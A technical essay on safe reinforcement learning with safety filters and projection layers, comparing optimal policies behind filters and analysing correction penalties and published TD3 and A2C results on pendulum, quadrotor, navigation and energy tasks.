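### Three different optima

"Optimal" can refer to three policies here. The first is the best unrestricted policy, which earns the most reward when nothing limits its actions. The second is that same policy with the filter attached after training. The third is the best safe policy, which earns the most reward among all policies that choose only actions in $S(x)$.

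In the running example, suppose that executing the action $a$ has the value

$$Q(a) = -\left[(a_1 - 1)^2 + 9\,(a_2 - 1)^2\right]$$

| Policy | Proposed action | Executed action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted, no filter | (1, 1) | (1, 1), unsafe | 0 |
| Best unrestricted, projected afterwards | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | −2.5 |
| Best safe | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.9 |

The projection lowers both components equally because that gives the closest safe action. But a shortfall in the second component is penalized nine times as heavily as one in the first, so it is better to take most of the reduction from the first. The two shortfalls must add up to 1, and the total penalty is smallest when they are 0.9 in the first component and 0.1 in the second. With equal weights, the projected action would have been the best safe action.

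Training through the safety layer closes this gap. The proposal (1, 1) projects to (0.5, 0.5), where the critic's slope is (1, 9). Multiplying that slope by the projection's Jacobian gives (−4, 4). A gradient step of size 0.1 moves the proposal to (0.6, 1.4), which projects to (0.1, 0.9). The critic's slope there is (1.8, 1.8), which is normal to the boundary, so the gradient through the projection is zero and training stops at the best safe action.

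Over many steps, projecting actions only after training can lose much more. Suppose a robot's goal is behind a wide wall. A policy trained without the wall drives straight at the goal, and the filter stops the robot at the wall and keeps it there, while the best safe policy goes around. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason, which is that the filter minimizes the change to the present action regardless of the effect on long-term return. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) mentions another problem from earlier control studies. A policy unaware of the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, and the repeated overrides make the system oscillate.

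### Projecting after Q-learning

Gros and colleagues make this argument against projecting a policy learned by Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the value of every action, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, and the policy picks the action with the best estimate. Gros and colleagues treat $Q$ as a cost, so their policy minimizes it.

If the system only ever executes safe actions, the learned $Q$ can be accurate only for those actions. Picking the action that minimises $Q$ is optimal if that action is safe. A minimum outside the safe set may be an artefact of extrapolation, and even if it is real, the safe action closest to it need not be the one with the lowest $Q$, as in the (0.5, 0.5) example.

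Their remedy is to skip the projection and minimize the cost directly inside the safe set:

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(x) = \arg\min_{a \in S(x)} Q(x,a)$$

They prove that this is the best safe policy if $Q$ is exact for all safe actions. In some state, a better safe policy would have to choose a safe action with a lower cost than the minimum, which is impossible. In the running example, the remedy returns (0.1, 0.9) immediately.

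The same restriction has to apply during training, so the regression target must use the best safe next action. Suppose one safe action leads to state B and another leads to state C. In B, an unsafe action would earn 10, but the best safe one earns 1. In C, the best safe action earns 5. If the target uses the best of all next actions, B appears to be worth 10, so the policy goes there and earns 1 instead of 5. SARSA, a variant of Q-learning whose target uses the next action the policy actually takes, needs no change because the policy takes only safe actions.

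The remedy requires optimizing over the learned function at every step. If that function is a neural network, the search can end in a local minimum, whereas projection onto a convex set has a single solution. Gros and colleagues suggest formulating the problem with robust predictive control. They say the return lost by projecting afterwards depends on the problem, but do not estimate it.

Their objection does not apply when Q-learning trains on proposals and the filter is part of the environment. It then learns a value of −2.5 for (1, 1) and −0.9 for (0.6, 1.4), so the policy prefers the second proposal. Oh and colleagues cite this work as an example of the common view that filtering limits the achievable performance, but the two results are compatible because this work applies the filter after the optimization, while Oh and colleagues have it present throughout.

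### The same optimum in both arrangements

Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, the optimal value function is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or a safety layer in the policy (Theorem 1).

If both arrangements use the same system, reward and safe sets, they differ only in whether the projection is part of the system or part of the policy. A network with given weights therefore gets the same return in both.

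The projection must also map each action to a single safe action, which is why Markgraf and colleagues assume a convex safe set. The comparison doesn't otherwise depend on convexity, so a non-convex set with a fixed rule for breaking ties would also work.

Every safe action must be the projection of some action the policy can output. This holds if the policy can output every safe action, because the projection leaves safe actions unchanged.

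The last step is a proof by contradiction. Suppose some safe policy earns more than the projected version of the best policy learned with the filter in the environment. Each action of the safe policy is the projection of some proposed action. A policy that makes those proposals would earn the same higher return with the filter in the environment, so the original policy could not have been the best. The proof therefore requires that the available policies include the constructed one and that the reward depend only on the executed action.

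The theorem compares the two arrangements only with each other. If $S(x)$ leaves out a good, safe action, neither arrangement can take it. Markgraf and colleagues add that the result gives limited practical guidance, because algorithms rarely find optimal policies in continuous problems.

### How permissive the filter must be

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) use a filter that replaces an unsafe action with a random safe one. They give a theorem that if an algorithm converges to the best policy in the original environment, it converges to the best safe policy behind the filter. The premise seems too weak as worded, because the filtered environment is a different one and the algorithm has to converge there. "Safe" here means whatever the filter's monitor accepts.

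Oh and colleagues address both points. They take a set of failure states that the system must never enter, and define $\Omega^*$ as the largest set of non-failure states that some policy can keep the system inside forever. For the car approaching a wall, $\Omega^*$ contains every state with enough room left to brake. From any state outside $\Omega^*$, every policy has some chance of eventually failing.

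A perfect filter, by their definition, meets two conditions in every state in $\Omega^*$:

- It always executes an action after which every possible next state is in $\Omega^*$.
- It leaves every action that already has this property unchanged.

The filter must therefore intervene exactly when an action could take the system out of $\Omega^*$. Projection meets the definition if $S(x)$ contains *all* the actions that keep the system in $\Omega^*$. An emergency brake that replaces every unsafe action with full braking also meets it.

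The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that training episodes start in $\Omega^*$ and that rewards are bounded. The system, the reward and the filter must not change over time. There are also technical conditions on measurability. It has three parts:

1. The system stays in $\Omega^*$ throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that converges on every stationary, discounted decision process with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
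3. If a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered process, then the policy together with the filter is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

The proof of the third part compares two Bellman equations. For any estimate $V$ of the state values,

$$\sup_{u}\left\{ r(x,\Phi(x,u)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(x') \mid x,\Phi(x,u)\right] \right\} = \sup_{a \in S(x)}\left\{ r(x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(x') \mid x,a\right] \right\}$$

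The left side is the maximum over all proposals, and the right side is the maximum over all safe actions. They are equal because the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions. Each application of either side shrinks the difference between any two value estimates by a factor of $\gamma$, so both equations have the same single solution. In the running example, both maxima are −0.9, although the proposal (1, 1) gives only −2.5.

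The proof holds whichever safe action replaces an unsafe one. Projection, random replacement and emergency braking all have the same optimum, even though they give the learning algorithm very different signals during training.

### Experiments with imperfect filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe reinforcement learning tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly along a circle inside a square wall.

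They learned a backup policy and a safety value function, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter used the learned function to judge whether an action was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 backup actions, and accepted the action only if the car could slow almost to a stop without violating the constraints. Both filters replaced rejected actions with the backup policy's action, so neither was a projection.

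Oh and colleagues trained policies with SAC behind each filter and compared them with plain SAC, with episodes ending after a violation, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. They ran each method with five random seeds and the same training budget of 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filtered policies finished with about the same return as plain SAC, and CPO needed far more training to reach that return. On Circle, the policy behind the rollout-based filter earned a significantly higher return than all the others.

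These results show that a filter need not reduce the return, but they are not a close test of the theorem. Neither filter was perfect, and the baselines do not establish the best safe policy's return. For the value-based filter, Oh and colleagues tried several safety margins and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, so they partly tuned its permissiveness for performance. The circle lies inside the wall, and in the Goal task the shortest path often avoids all obstacles, so the best policies may rarely have needed the actions near the limit that an overly cautious filter would block.

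### The cost of a cautious or inaccurate filter

If the designer uses a smaller set in which the system can also stay forever, the Bellman argument still holds for that set, and training can find the best policy within it. But no amount of training can achieve a higher return that requires leaving the smaller set.

In the running example, tightening the limit from 1 to $1 - m$ lowers the best value from −0.9 to $-0.9\,(1+m)^2$, which is about −1.30 when $m = 0.2$. For a very small margin $m$, the best value drops by about $1.8m$, with the same 1.8 that appeared in the critic's slope at (0.1, 0.9). If the best safe action were well inside the limit, a small margin would not lower the best value.

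The loss can also increase in jumps. A robot 0.8 metres wide fits through a 1-metre doorway, but a margin of 0.15 metres on each side closes the doorway and forces a detour. Convex inner approximations can have a similar effect. If it is safe to steer either left or right of an obstacle, a convex subset of the safe actions may include only one side, and the better route may be on the other. A control barrier function's rate limit can also be conservative, as when $\alpha = 0.5$ made the car brake although it could safely have held its speed for another second.

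A linearized constraint can be too strict or too loose. Suppose the filter enforces $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$, but the true limit is $a_1 + c\,a_2 \le 1$. The best action the filter allows is (0.1, 0.9), with a reward of −0.9. If $c = 0.9$, the filter is too strict at this action, and a safe action could achieve −0.74. If $c = 1.1$, the filter's best action exceeds the true limit by 0.09. The best safe action has a reward of −1.07, so the unsafe policy looks better if judged by reward alone.

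In both cases, the filtered process is still an ordinary decision process, so learning can converge, but to the solution of the wrong problem. Training maximizes the return, so it tends to favour the places where the linear model is too permissive. A high return behind an approximate filter is therefore not evidence that the filter is accurate.

### Filters with memory and filters that change

The theorem by Oh and colleagues requires the filter to be a fixed function of the current state and the proposed action. A filter with internal memory can break this condition. It might keep control for several steps after an intervention, or reuse its previous plan when its solver fails. The same proposed action in the same state can then lead to different executed actions, and the policy's input doesn't determine which.

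Suppose that, to protect the power supply, the filter in the running example allows a total of 1 on odd steps and 0.6 on even steps. The projection preserves the difference between the two components of an unsafe proposal. The best difference is 0.8 on odd steps and 1.12 on even steps. A policy that cannot tell the steps apart must use the same difference on both, and the best compromise, 0.96, lowers the reward by 0.064 per step. Adding the filter's memory to the policy's input solves this problem because the process then has an ordinary state again. The best policy behind the filter may still get less reward than the best safe policy, because the filter removes safe actions on even steps.

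Some methods change the filter during training. REVEL, from *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), updates both its safety monitor and its backup controller. Each new filter creates a new filtered process, which may have a different optimal policy. The convergence result applies only once the filter stops changing, and only if the algorithm still explores enough to discover newly permitted actions.

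Zhang and colleagues train a filter network alongside the policy but hold it fixed during each policy update, so each update concerns one well-defined process. They prove an equality like Oh and colleagues' if the filter is perfect, the optimization is global, and the available policies include an optimal one. They state that this proof does not provide a guarantee for their learned filter, which only approximates a projection.

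On a simulated humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom, the method reached a safety rate of 99.95% in a walking task and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The missing 3% could be unavoidable for any safe policy, or it could come from the filter or the training. Only a comparison with the best safe policy could distinguish these explanations.

### When the policy is too simple

A real network can represent only some policies, so the best policy it can represent may be worse than the best safe policy. Both arrangements still have the same best return, because the same weights produce the same executed actions in both.

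Sometimes projection produces the best safe policy from a policy too simple to represent it. Suppose the state is a number $x$ between 0 and 2, the reward is highest when the action equals $x$, and actions must not exceed 1. The best safe action is $\min(x, 1)$. A linear policy cannot produce the bend at $x = 1$, but filtering the linear policy $u = x$ gives the best safe action in every state. No other linear policy does this, so the best linear policy to use with the filter has to propose unsafe actions whenever $x$ is above 1.

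### An optimum that training may not reach

The theorems prove that a good policy exists and that a near-optimal policy in the filtered process is near-optimal among safe ones, but not that gradient training will find such a policy. Oh and colleagues give tabular Q-learning and certain actor-critic methods as examples of algorithms covered by the second part of their theorem, and add that conditions such as sufficient exploration must also hold in the filtered process. A deep network trained with DDPG has no comparable guarantee.

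One example is the policy that stayed at (1, 1) because of the zero-gradient problem. The filter satisfied every premise and the optimum was (0, 0), but (1, 1) is technically a local maximum of the filtered process.

The direction of the critic's slope distinguishes this failure from the success at (0.1, 0.9). Suppose training has stopped at an unsafe proposal with one active constraint, whose gradient is $g$. The critic's slope at the executed action must then be $\kappa\, g$ for some number $\kappa$. If $Q$ is concave and the safe set is convex, the KKT conditions imply that the executed action is the best safe one exactly when $\kappa \ge 0$. At (0.1, 0.9), $\kappa$ is 1.8, so only unsafe actions could be better. In the failed example, $\kappa$ is −1 at (0.5, 0.5), so moving further into the safe set would raise the return.

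When several constraints are active at the best safe action, the slope of $Q$ is a weighted sum of their gradients, and every weight must be non-negative. The policy stuck at the corner (0.2, 0.8) had the slope (1.6, −1.6), which is −1.6 times (1, 1) plus 3.2 times (1, 0). The negative weight on (1, 1), the gradient of the sum constraint, shows that this constraint should not have been active. An engineer could run this check on a stalled policy if the critic is accurate near the boundary. If $Q$ is not concave, a better action may exist elsewhere even when every weight is non-negative.

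### Many optimal proposals

Even when training succeeds, the filtered process often has no single best proposal. Because of action aliasing, every proposal of the form $(0.1 + \zeta,\ 0.9 + \zeta)$ with $\zeta \ge 0$ earns the optimal −0.9. The policy can choose a different $\zeta$ in every state without changing its return, so there are infinitely many optimal policies. If the best safe action lies in the interior of the safe set, no other proposal projects onto it.

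The starting point determines which optimal proposal training reaches. Gradient steps through the layer keep the sum of an unsafe proposal's two components constant here, so a policy that starts at (1, 1) ends at (0.6, 1.4), with a correction of length 0.71. A policy that starts at (3, 3) ends at (2.6, 3.4), with a correction of length 3.54. Both end up executing (0.1, 0.9) and earn the same return.

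Other filters produce fewer ties between safe and unsafe proposals than projection does. With the random replacement that Hunt and colleagues use, an unsafe proposal has the average value of the safe actions, so it is worse than the best safe action unless all safe actions are equally good. With an emergency brake, an unsafe proposal is optimal only when braking is. With projection, an unsafe proposal has the same return as the safe action that replaces it, so training on return does not favor the safe proposal. The optimality result of Oh and colleagues therefore applies only to the policy and filter together, with the same filter still running after training.

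## Penalizing the size of the correction

Designers who want the policy itself to propose safe actions usually charge it for the correction, most often in proportion to its squared length:

$$h(x,u) = w\,\lVert u - \tilde u \rVert^2$$

The designer chooses the weight $w$. The proposal (1, 1) then costs $0.5w$, the proposal (2, 2) costs $4.5w$, and safe proposals cost nothing.

### Reward penalty, correction loss and penalty critic

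When the filter is part of the environment, the designer can simply subtract $h$ from the reward. The critic then learns $q_{\text{env}}(x,u) - q_{\text{pen}}(x,u)$, where $q_{\text{pen}}$ is the expected discounted sum of the present charge and all later ones. A deterministic policy follows the slope of that difference:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\,\big(\nabla_u q_{\text{env}}(x,u) - \nabla_u q_{\text{pen}}(x,u)\big)\right]$$

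The reward penalty is practically free. Markgraf and colleagues measured 0.98 to 1.00 times the training time without it.

With a safety layer in the policy, a reward penalty works badly. The critic receives only the executed action, and (0.5, 0.5) may have come from (1, 1) or from (2, 2), so the critic can only average their different charges. The projection's Jacobian $M$ would remove the normal part of its slope anyway. Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, put the charge in the policy's training loss instead, where it bypasses the critic. This correction loss gives

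$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\,\big(M\,\nabla_{\tilde u}\, q(x,\tilde u) - 2w\,(u - \tilde u)\big)\right]$$

The gradient of the second term can be computed without differentiating the solver. Differentiating $w\lVert u - \tilde u\rVert^2$ gives $2w\,(I - M)(u - \tilde u)$, which simplifies to $2w\,(u - \tilde u)$ because the correction is normal to the boundary and so $M(u - \tilde u) = 0$.

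The correction loss charges for the present correction only, which Markgraf and colleagues call myopic. They propose a penalty critic for the safety layer, a separate network that takes the *proposed* action and learns $q_{\text{pen}}$ by regression towards

$$w\,\lVert u - \tilde u\rVert^2 + \gamma\, q_{\text{pen}}(x', u')$$

where $u'$ is the policy's next proposal, before projection. The policy gradient becomes

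$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\,\big(M\,\nabla_{\tilde u}\, q(x,\tilde u) - \nabla_u q_{\text{pen}}(x,u)\big)\right]$$

If all critics are exact, this equals the gradient of the reward penalty, since $\nabla_u q_{\text{env}} = M\,\nabla_{\tilde u}\, q$.

For a stochastic policy, the reward penalty and the penalty critic both subtract a penalty advantage from the ordinary advantage before multiplying by the proposal's score. The correction loss applies to the Gaussian's mean and the projection of that mean.

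### What looking ahead changes

The car from the first section shows the difference. It is 4 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, and any acceleration of zero or less is safe. Suppose the policy will propose an acceleration of 0 in the next state, whatever it does now. If the car coasts for a second, it must then brake fully, so the filter corrects the next proposal from 0 to −1. If the car brakes at −0.5 now, the next correction is only about 0.2.

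Neither coasting nor braking early needs a correction at the current step, so the correction loss is the same for both. With $w = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a one-step lookahead, the reward penalty and the penalty critic penalize coasting by 0.9 and braking early by about 0.035.

But this foresight depends on what the policy currently proposes. Once the policy has learned to propose −1 after coasting, coasting leads to no penalty. Until then, the penalty can steer the car away from a good route only because the policy still makes poor proposals along it. If the policy then rarely takes that route, it gets little data for improving those proposals.

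Splitting $q_{\text{pen}}$ into its present and future parts shows where the foresight acts. The next state depends only on the executed action, so the future part passes through the projection:

$$\nabla_u q_{\text{pen}}(x,u) = 2w\,(u - \tilde u) + M\,\nabla_{\tilde u}\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v_{\text{pen}}(x') \mid x, \tilde u\right]$$

Here $v_{\text{pen}}(x')$ is the expected discounted penalty from the next state on. Inside the safe set, the correction is zero and $M = I$, so the gradient comes entirely from future corrections. At an unsafe proposal, $M$ keeps only the part of that future gradient that lies along the boundary. An exact penalty critic therefore pushes an unsafe proposal towards the safe set exactly as strongly as the correction loss does.

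### Squared and unsquared distances

In the earlier example, the policy is stuck at (1, 1), the return is $-(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$, and the best action is (0, 0). The return contributes no gradient at (1, 1). With $w = 1$, the squared correction loss contributes (−1, −1), so a gradient step of size 0.1 moves the proposal to (0.9, 0.9). Each update reduces the correction to 80% of its previous length, and the gradient from the loss shrinks in proportion. After 20 updates, the proposal is about (0.506, 0.506).

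The proposal never crosses the boundary, so the system still executes (0.5, 0.5) and earns −0.5, as it did without the loss. The squared loss has made the proposal almost safe but has not improved the return.

The unsquared distance $w\lVert u - \tilde u\rVert$ has a gradient of constant length $w$ outside the safe set. With the same weight and step size, each component of the proposal falls by about 0.071 per update. The eighth update takes the proposal to (0.43, 0.43), inside the safe set, where only the return's gradient acts and moves it to (0, 0). If the best action is on the boundary, the gradient's constant length makes the proposal keep crossing the boundary unless the step size shrinks.

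Chen and colleagues recommend their loss partly because it helps when the best action is in the interior of the safe set. Their figure for this case shows the gradients of the return running along the boundary and those of the added loss pointing inwards. The caption gives the plain distance as an example of the loss, but the training algorithm uses the squared distance, whose gradient shrinks to zero at the boundary, where a push is still needed to move the proposed action inside. An optimizer that uses momentum or rescales small gradients may still carry the proposal across.

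Markgraf and colleagues observed the limitation when they repeated their 50-update illustration in a frozen state whose best action was inside the safe set. The policy stopped on the boundary with the squared correction loss but reached the interior with the penalty critic.

By the formula above, an exact penalty critic would push the proposal across the boundary no more than the loss did, so approximation error probably helped. Let $s$ be the signed distance of the proposal from the boundary, positive outside the safe set. For $w = 1$, the true squared penalty is $s^2$ outside and zero inside. The best quadratic fit between $s = -1$ and $s = 1$ is $0.5s^2 + 0.375s$. Its slope at the boundary is 0.375 instead of zero, and its minimum is 0.375 inside the safe set. A neural network fits more closely, but any smoothing of this kind pushes the proposal inwards.

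### Does a penalty change the best policy?

Markgraf and colleagues write that a penalty changes the optimization goal, and that the correction loss and the reward penalty target different optimal value functions. Both statements are true of policies that still propose unsafe actions, but the best policy often stays the same.

Suppose the policy can propose the best safe action directly in every state. If it does, it incurs no penalty and earns the highest return any safe policy can earn. No other policy can do better, because the penalty can only worsen the objective. This holds for the reward penalty, the correction loss and the penalty critic, with any positive weight.

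The penalty also breaks the ties that action aliasing creates. In the example where (0.1, 0.9) is the best safe action, with a value of −0.9, every proposal $(0.1 + \zeta,\ 0.9 + \zeta)$ with $\zeta \ge 0$ has that same value without the penalty. With the penalty, the value becomes $-0.9 - 2w\zeta^2$, so only the safe proposal, $\zeta = 0$, remains optimal.

The premise fails when the policy is too simple. In the last section, the linear policy $u = x$ produced the best safe action $\min(x, 1)$ only because the filter capped its actions at 1. If the reward is the negative squared error and the states are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average return is −0.167. A very heavy penalty forces every proposal to be at or below 1. The best linear policy is then $u = 0.5 + 0.25x$, and the average return falls to −0.25.

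It also fails for a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, because the policy cannot propose one action reliably. Take the clipping example, where the limit is 1 and the return equals the executed action. Without a penalty, moving the mean $m$ further past the limit always raises the return, which approaches 1. With a squared penalty, the best mean satisfies

$$P(u < 1) = 2w\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, u - 1)\right]$$

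The left side is the gain in return from raising the mean slightly, and the right side is the extra charge.

| Standard deviation | Weight | Best mean | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With a standard deviation of 1, the penalty reduces the return by more than half. The number of standard deviations between the best mean and the limit depends only on the product of the penalty weight and the standard deviation. A policy that also learns its standard deviation can avoid this loss by shrinking the standard deviation towards zero, which the penalty further encourages.

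### Constant and proportional charges

Some designers apply the same penalty to every intervention, whatever its size. The proposed actions (0.6, 0.6) and (2, 2) then receive equal penalties, so the exact penalty is flat outside the safe set, and its gradient gives a deterministic policy no direction back toward the set.

A random policy gets a signal, but only from proposals that cross the limit. In the clipping example with a standard deviation of 1, a fixed penalty of 1 pushes the mean down with a gradient of 0.24 when the mean is 2, but only 0.004 when the mean is 4. With a squared penalty and $w = 1$, the corresponding gradients are 2.2 and 6.0.

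The experimental evidence for this advantage is thinner than the argument. Markgraf and Althoff (2023), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Price-Based Demand Response*, trained five simulated households to run a battery and a heating system on one January day. Each household had its own predictive filter, and prices rose with total demand. They compared a reward with a charge proportional to the correction against a reward without one, using MAPPO and IPPO, two versions of PPO for several agents. MAPPO's critic gets information about all the households during training, and IPPO's does not. They trained each variant six times and tested the best models:

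| Algorithm | Penalty | Corrections | Community cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | No | 446 | 6,799 |
| MAPPO | Yes | 48 | 6,643 |
| IPPO | No | 408 | 6,798 |
| IPPO | Yes | 98 | 6,704 |

A planner with perfect knowledge of the day achieved a cost of 6,564, so the penalty removed about two thirds of MAPPO's excess cost. Training also converged faster. These results strongly support using some penalty over none, but they cover only a single day and the best runs.

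Markgraf and colleagues cite the conference version of this work as showing that proportional penalties often outperform constant penalties or none, and add that Bejarano and colleagues confirmed this on quadrotor hardware. The workshop paper, however, has no runs with a constant penalty. Markgraf and colleagues also list Wang (2022), *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, among the methods that penalize the distance between the proposed and executed actions. Wang put a barrier-function safety layer around a motion planner for highway driving. This example shows that designers use proportional penalties in demanding applications, but not how a constant penalty would have performed.

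A penalty proportional to the size of the correction can still change abruptly. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) notes that with existing predictive filters, the size of the intervention is typically not continuous. For a fixed set of safe actions, the distance to the set varies continuously with the proposed action, so the jumps presumably come from changes in the state that abruptly add or remove feasible plans. The suggested alternative is to score a proposed action by the value of a continuous barrier function at the state it would lead to.

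*CBF-RL* (2025) objects more broadly that both fixed and proportional penalties slow training because they leave the policy to find safer actions by itself. This is consistent with the faster convergence in the household experiment, which compared training with a penalty to training without one.

### Whether the correction loss earns its place

Chen and colleagues trained a heating controller for a simulated 600-square-metre building. Every 15 minutes, the network planned water temperatures for the next three hours, and the layer projected the whole plan onto limits that should keep the rooms comfortable. They set the weight of the correction loss to 10.

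Their controller finished with an average heating demand of 33,271, compared with 36,068 for a version that projected its actions but did not pass gradients through the projection. Both had standard deviations of about 2,000 across five random seeds, so the 8% gap suggests, but does not establish, that differentiating the projection helps. They did not test the controller without the correction loss, so these results don't show whether that loss helps.

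According to their own analysis, the loss should also help little in the building case. Heating uses energy, so the best plan keeps the temperature at the lower limit of comfort, which is on the boundary of the safe set. They recommend the loss unless the designer is certain that the constraints will be active.

### Four tasks with TD3

Markgraf and colleagues include runs without any remedy in their comparison. Besides the pendulum, the quadrotor and the navigation task, they use an energy task, in which the policy sets the power of a building's battery and heat pump to balance comfort against the price of electricity. They tuned the learning algorithms without a filter and kept those settings throughout. For each variant, they tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, trained seven policies per weight and tested each policy with ten random seeds.

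The table shows the average test returns with TD3. The numbers in brackets are average interventions per episode.

| Task and remedy | None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, reward penalty | −11.5 (0) | −13.2 (0) | −29.3 (0) | −23.3 (0) | −45.5 (0) |
| Pendulum, correction loss | −10.5 (4) | −8.1 (1) | −8.8 (3) | −8.3 (1) | −8.5 (19) |
| Pendulum, penalty critic | −10.5 (4) | −8.7 (5) | −7.6 (9) | −9.6 (13) | −7.5 (17) |
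| Quadrotor, reward penalty | −49.4 (194) | −49.8 (170) | −43.8 (64) | −43.3 (66) | −42.8 (46) |
| Quadrotor, correction loss | −66.3 (200) | −66.9 (199) | −59.1 (170) | −50.0 (182) | −49.3 (193) |
| Quadrotor, penalty critic | −66.3 (200) | −62.5 (193) | −53.5 (145) | −54.2 (142) | −44.3 (135) |
| Navigation, reward penalty | −34.2 (84) | −34.2 (86) | −32.7 (80) | −39.1 (94) | −48.1 (97) |
| Navigation, correction loss | −51.3 (82) | −26.3 (42) | −26.1 (44) | −28.2 (43) | −28.9 (40) |
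| Navigation, penalty critic | −51.3 (82) | −31.7 (50) | −31.0 (43) | −36.1 (46) | −42.0 (39) |
| Energy, reward penalty | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −20.0 (0) | −23.1 (0) | −20.9 (0) |
| Energy, correction loss | −26.5 (23) | −21.6 (16) | −15.6 (14) | −13.6 (16) | −18.4 (9) |
| Energy, penalty critic | −26.5 (23) | −14.6 (14) | −12.7 (15) | −14.4 (11) | −12.6 (12) |

The reward penalty applies to the filter in the environment, and the other two remedies apply to the safety layer. Without remedies, the safety layer did much worse than the filter on every task except the pendulum. On the quadrotor, it scored −66.3, compared with −49.4 for the filter.

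The remedies reversed most of that damage. At its best weight, the penalty critic raised the layer's return on every task, and so did the correction loss. The penalty critic did better than the correction loss on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, but worse on navigation. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this difference to where the best actions lie. In navigation they are usually on the boundary of the safe set, so a loss that only pushes actions as far as the boundary is enough, whereas the other tasks often reward actions in the interior.

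The reward penalty has much more mixed results. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2 raised the return from −49.4 to −42.8 and cut interventions from 194 to 46 per episode. On the pendulum, the same weight lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5, although the unpenalized policy had almost never needed a correction. Every weight also worsened the return on the energy task, while interventions fell from 17 to between 0 and 3.

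The penalty probably did not change the best policy in these two tasks. On the pendulum, the correction loss reached −8.1 with about one intervention per episode, so there is a good policy that rarely incurs the penalty. The problem more likely arose in training. At a weight of 2, correcting a pendulum action by one unit subtracts 2 points from the reward, whereas leaning 0.3 radians from upright subtracts 0.09 per step. Penalties can therefore dominate the critic's training data and obscure the differences in return that the policy needs to learn from.

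The critic's smoothing also does more harm at higher weights. In the quadratic fit above, the false inward slope at the boundary is $0.375w$. If the return rises towards the boundary with a slope of 0.5, the policy still settles on the boundary with a weight of 1 but stops 0.125 short of it with a weight of 2, even though the best action is the same in both cases.

On navigation, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −34.2 to −48.1 and raised interventions from 84 to 97 per episode. But the number of interventions is a poor measure of the penalty's effect because it ignores their size. 84 corrections of length 0.5 would add a total penalty of $21w$, while 97 corrections of length 0.05 would add only about $0.24w$. On the quadrotor, the correction loss may likewise have made corrections smaller without eliminating them. At a weight of 2, it raised the return from −66.3 to −49.3 while the filter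 still intervened 193 times, which would happen if many proposals stopped just outside the boundary.

Markgraf and colleagues report that, by their statistical tests, one of the two improved layers always matched or beat the filter in the environment with a reward penalty. The comparison slightly favours the layer because it uses the best of eight combinations of remedy and weight for the layer but the best of four for the reward penalty, both chosen by test return. It also leaves out a weight of zero, which worked best for the filter on the pendulum and energy tasks. Including it narrows the gaps but does not reverse them. Small differences in the table mean little because the standard deviations are often between 5 and 20 points.

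### The A2C results and a faulty table

With A2C and no remedies, the filter in the environment and the safety layer give the same results, as the equivalence lemma predicts. Only the correction loss on the mean should give different results from the reward penalty.

| Task and remedy | None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, reward penalty | −177.1 (170) | −32.9 (1) | −24.6 (0) | −114.2 (51) | −156.4 (39) |
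| Pendulum, correction loss | −177.1 (170) | −7.6 (6) | −7.5 (8) | −8.0 (28) | −7.1 (12) |
| Quadrotor, reward penalty | −66.1 (200) | −50.5 (162) | −52.8 (98) | −50.3 (64) | −51.5 (80) |
| Quadrotor, correction loss | −66.1 (200) | −67.6 (198) | −58.6 (198) | −62.9 (197) | −63.8 (196) |
| Navigation, reward penalty | −19.5 (57) | −22.0 (66) | −41.3 (97) | −50.2 (100) | −56.1 (100) |
| Navigation, correction loss | −19.5 (57) | −24.8 (44) | −35.6 (61) | −38.6 (73) | −40.7 (65) |
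| Energy, reward penalty | −14.1 (17) | −14.1 (13) | −13.9 (7) | −13.7 (5) | −13.4 (2) |
| Energy, penalty critic | −14.1 (17) | −13.2 (11) | −13.0 (1) | −13.2 (0) | −13.4 (0) |

The published results for the penalty critic and the reward penalty are identical to the last digit on three of the four tasks. They differ only on the energy task, most clearly at a weight of 0.5, where the reward penalty left 7.3 interventions per episode and the penalty critic left 0.6.

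Markgraf and colleagues say the two remedies are equivalent for A2C and do not comment on the discrepancy. The updates are identical only if a single state critic learns the penalized reward in both cases. Separate networks for the return and the penalty would make different errors and so produce different updates. If only the energy runs used separate networks, that would explain the table, but a reporting error is just as possible. The returns differ by less than 1 point, and their standard deviations are nearly 8, so the discrepancy does not change the practical conclusion that penalties help slightly on this task.

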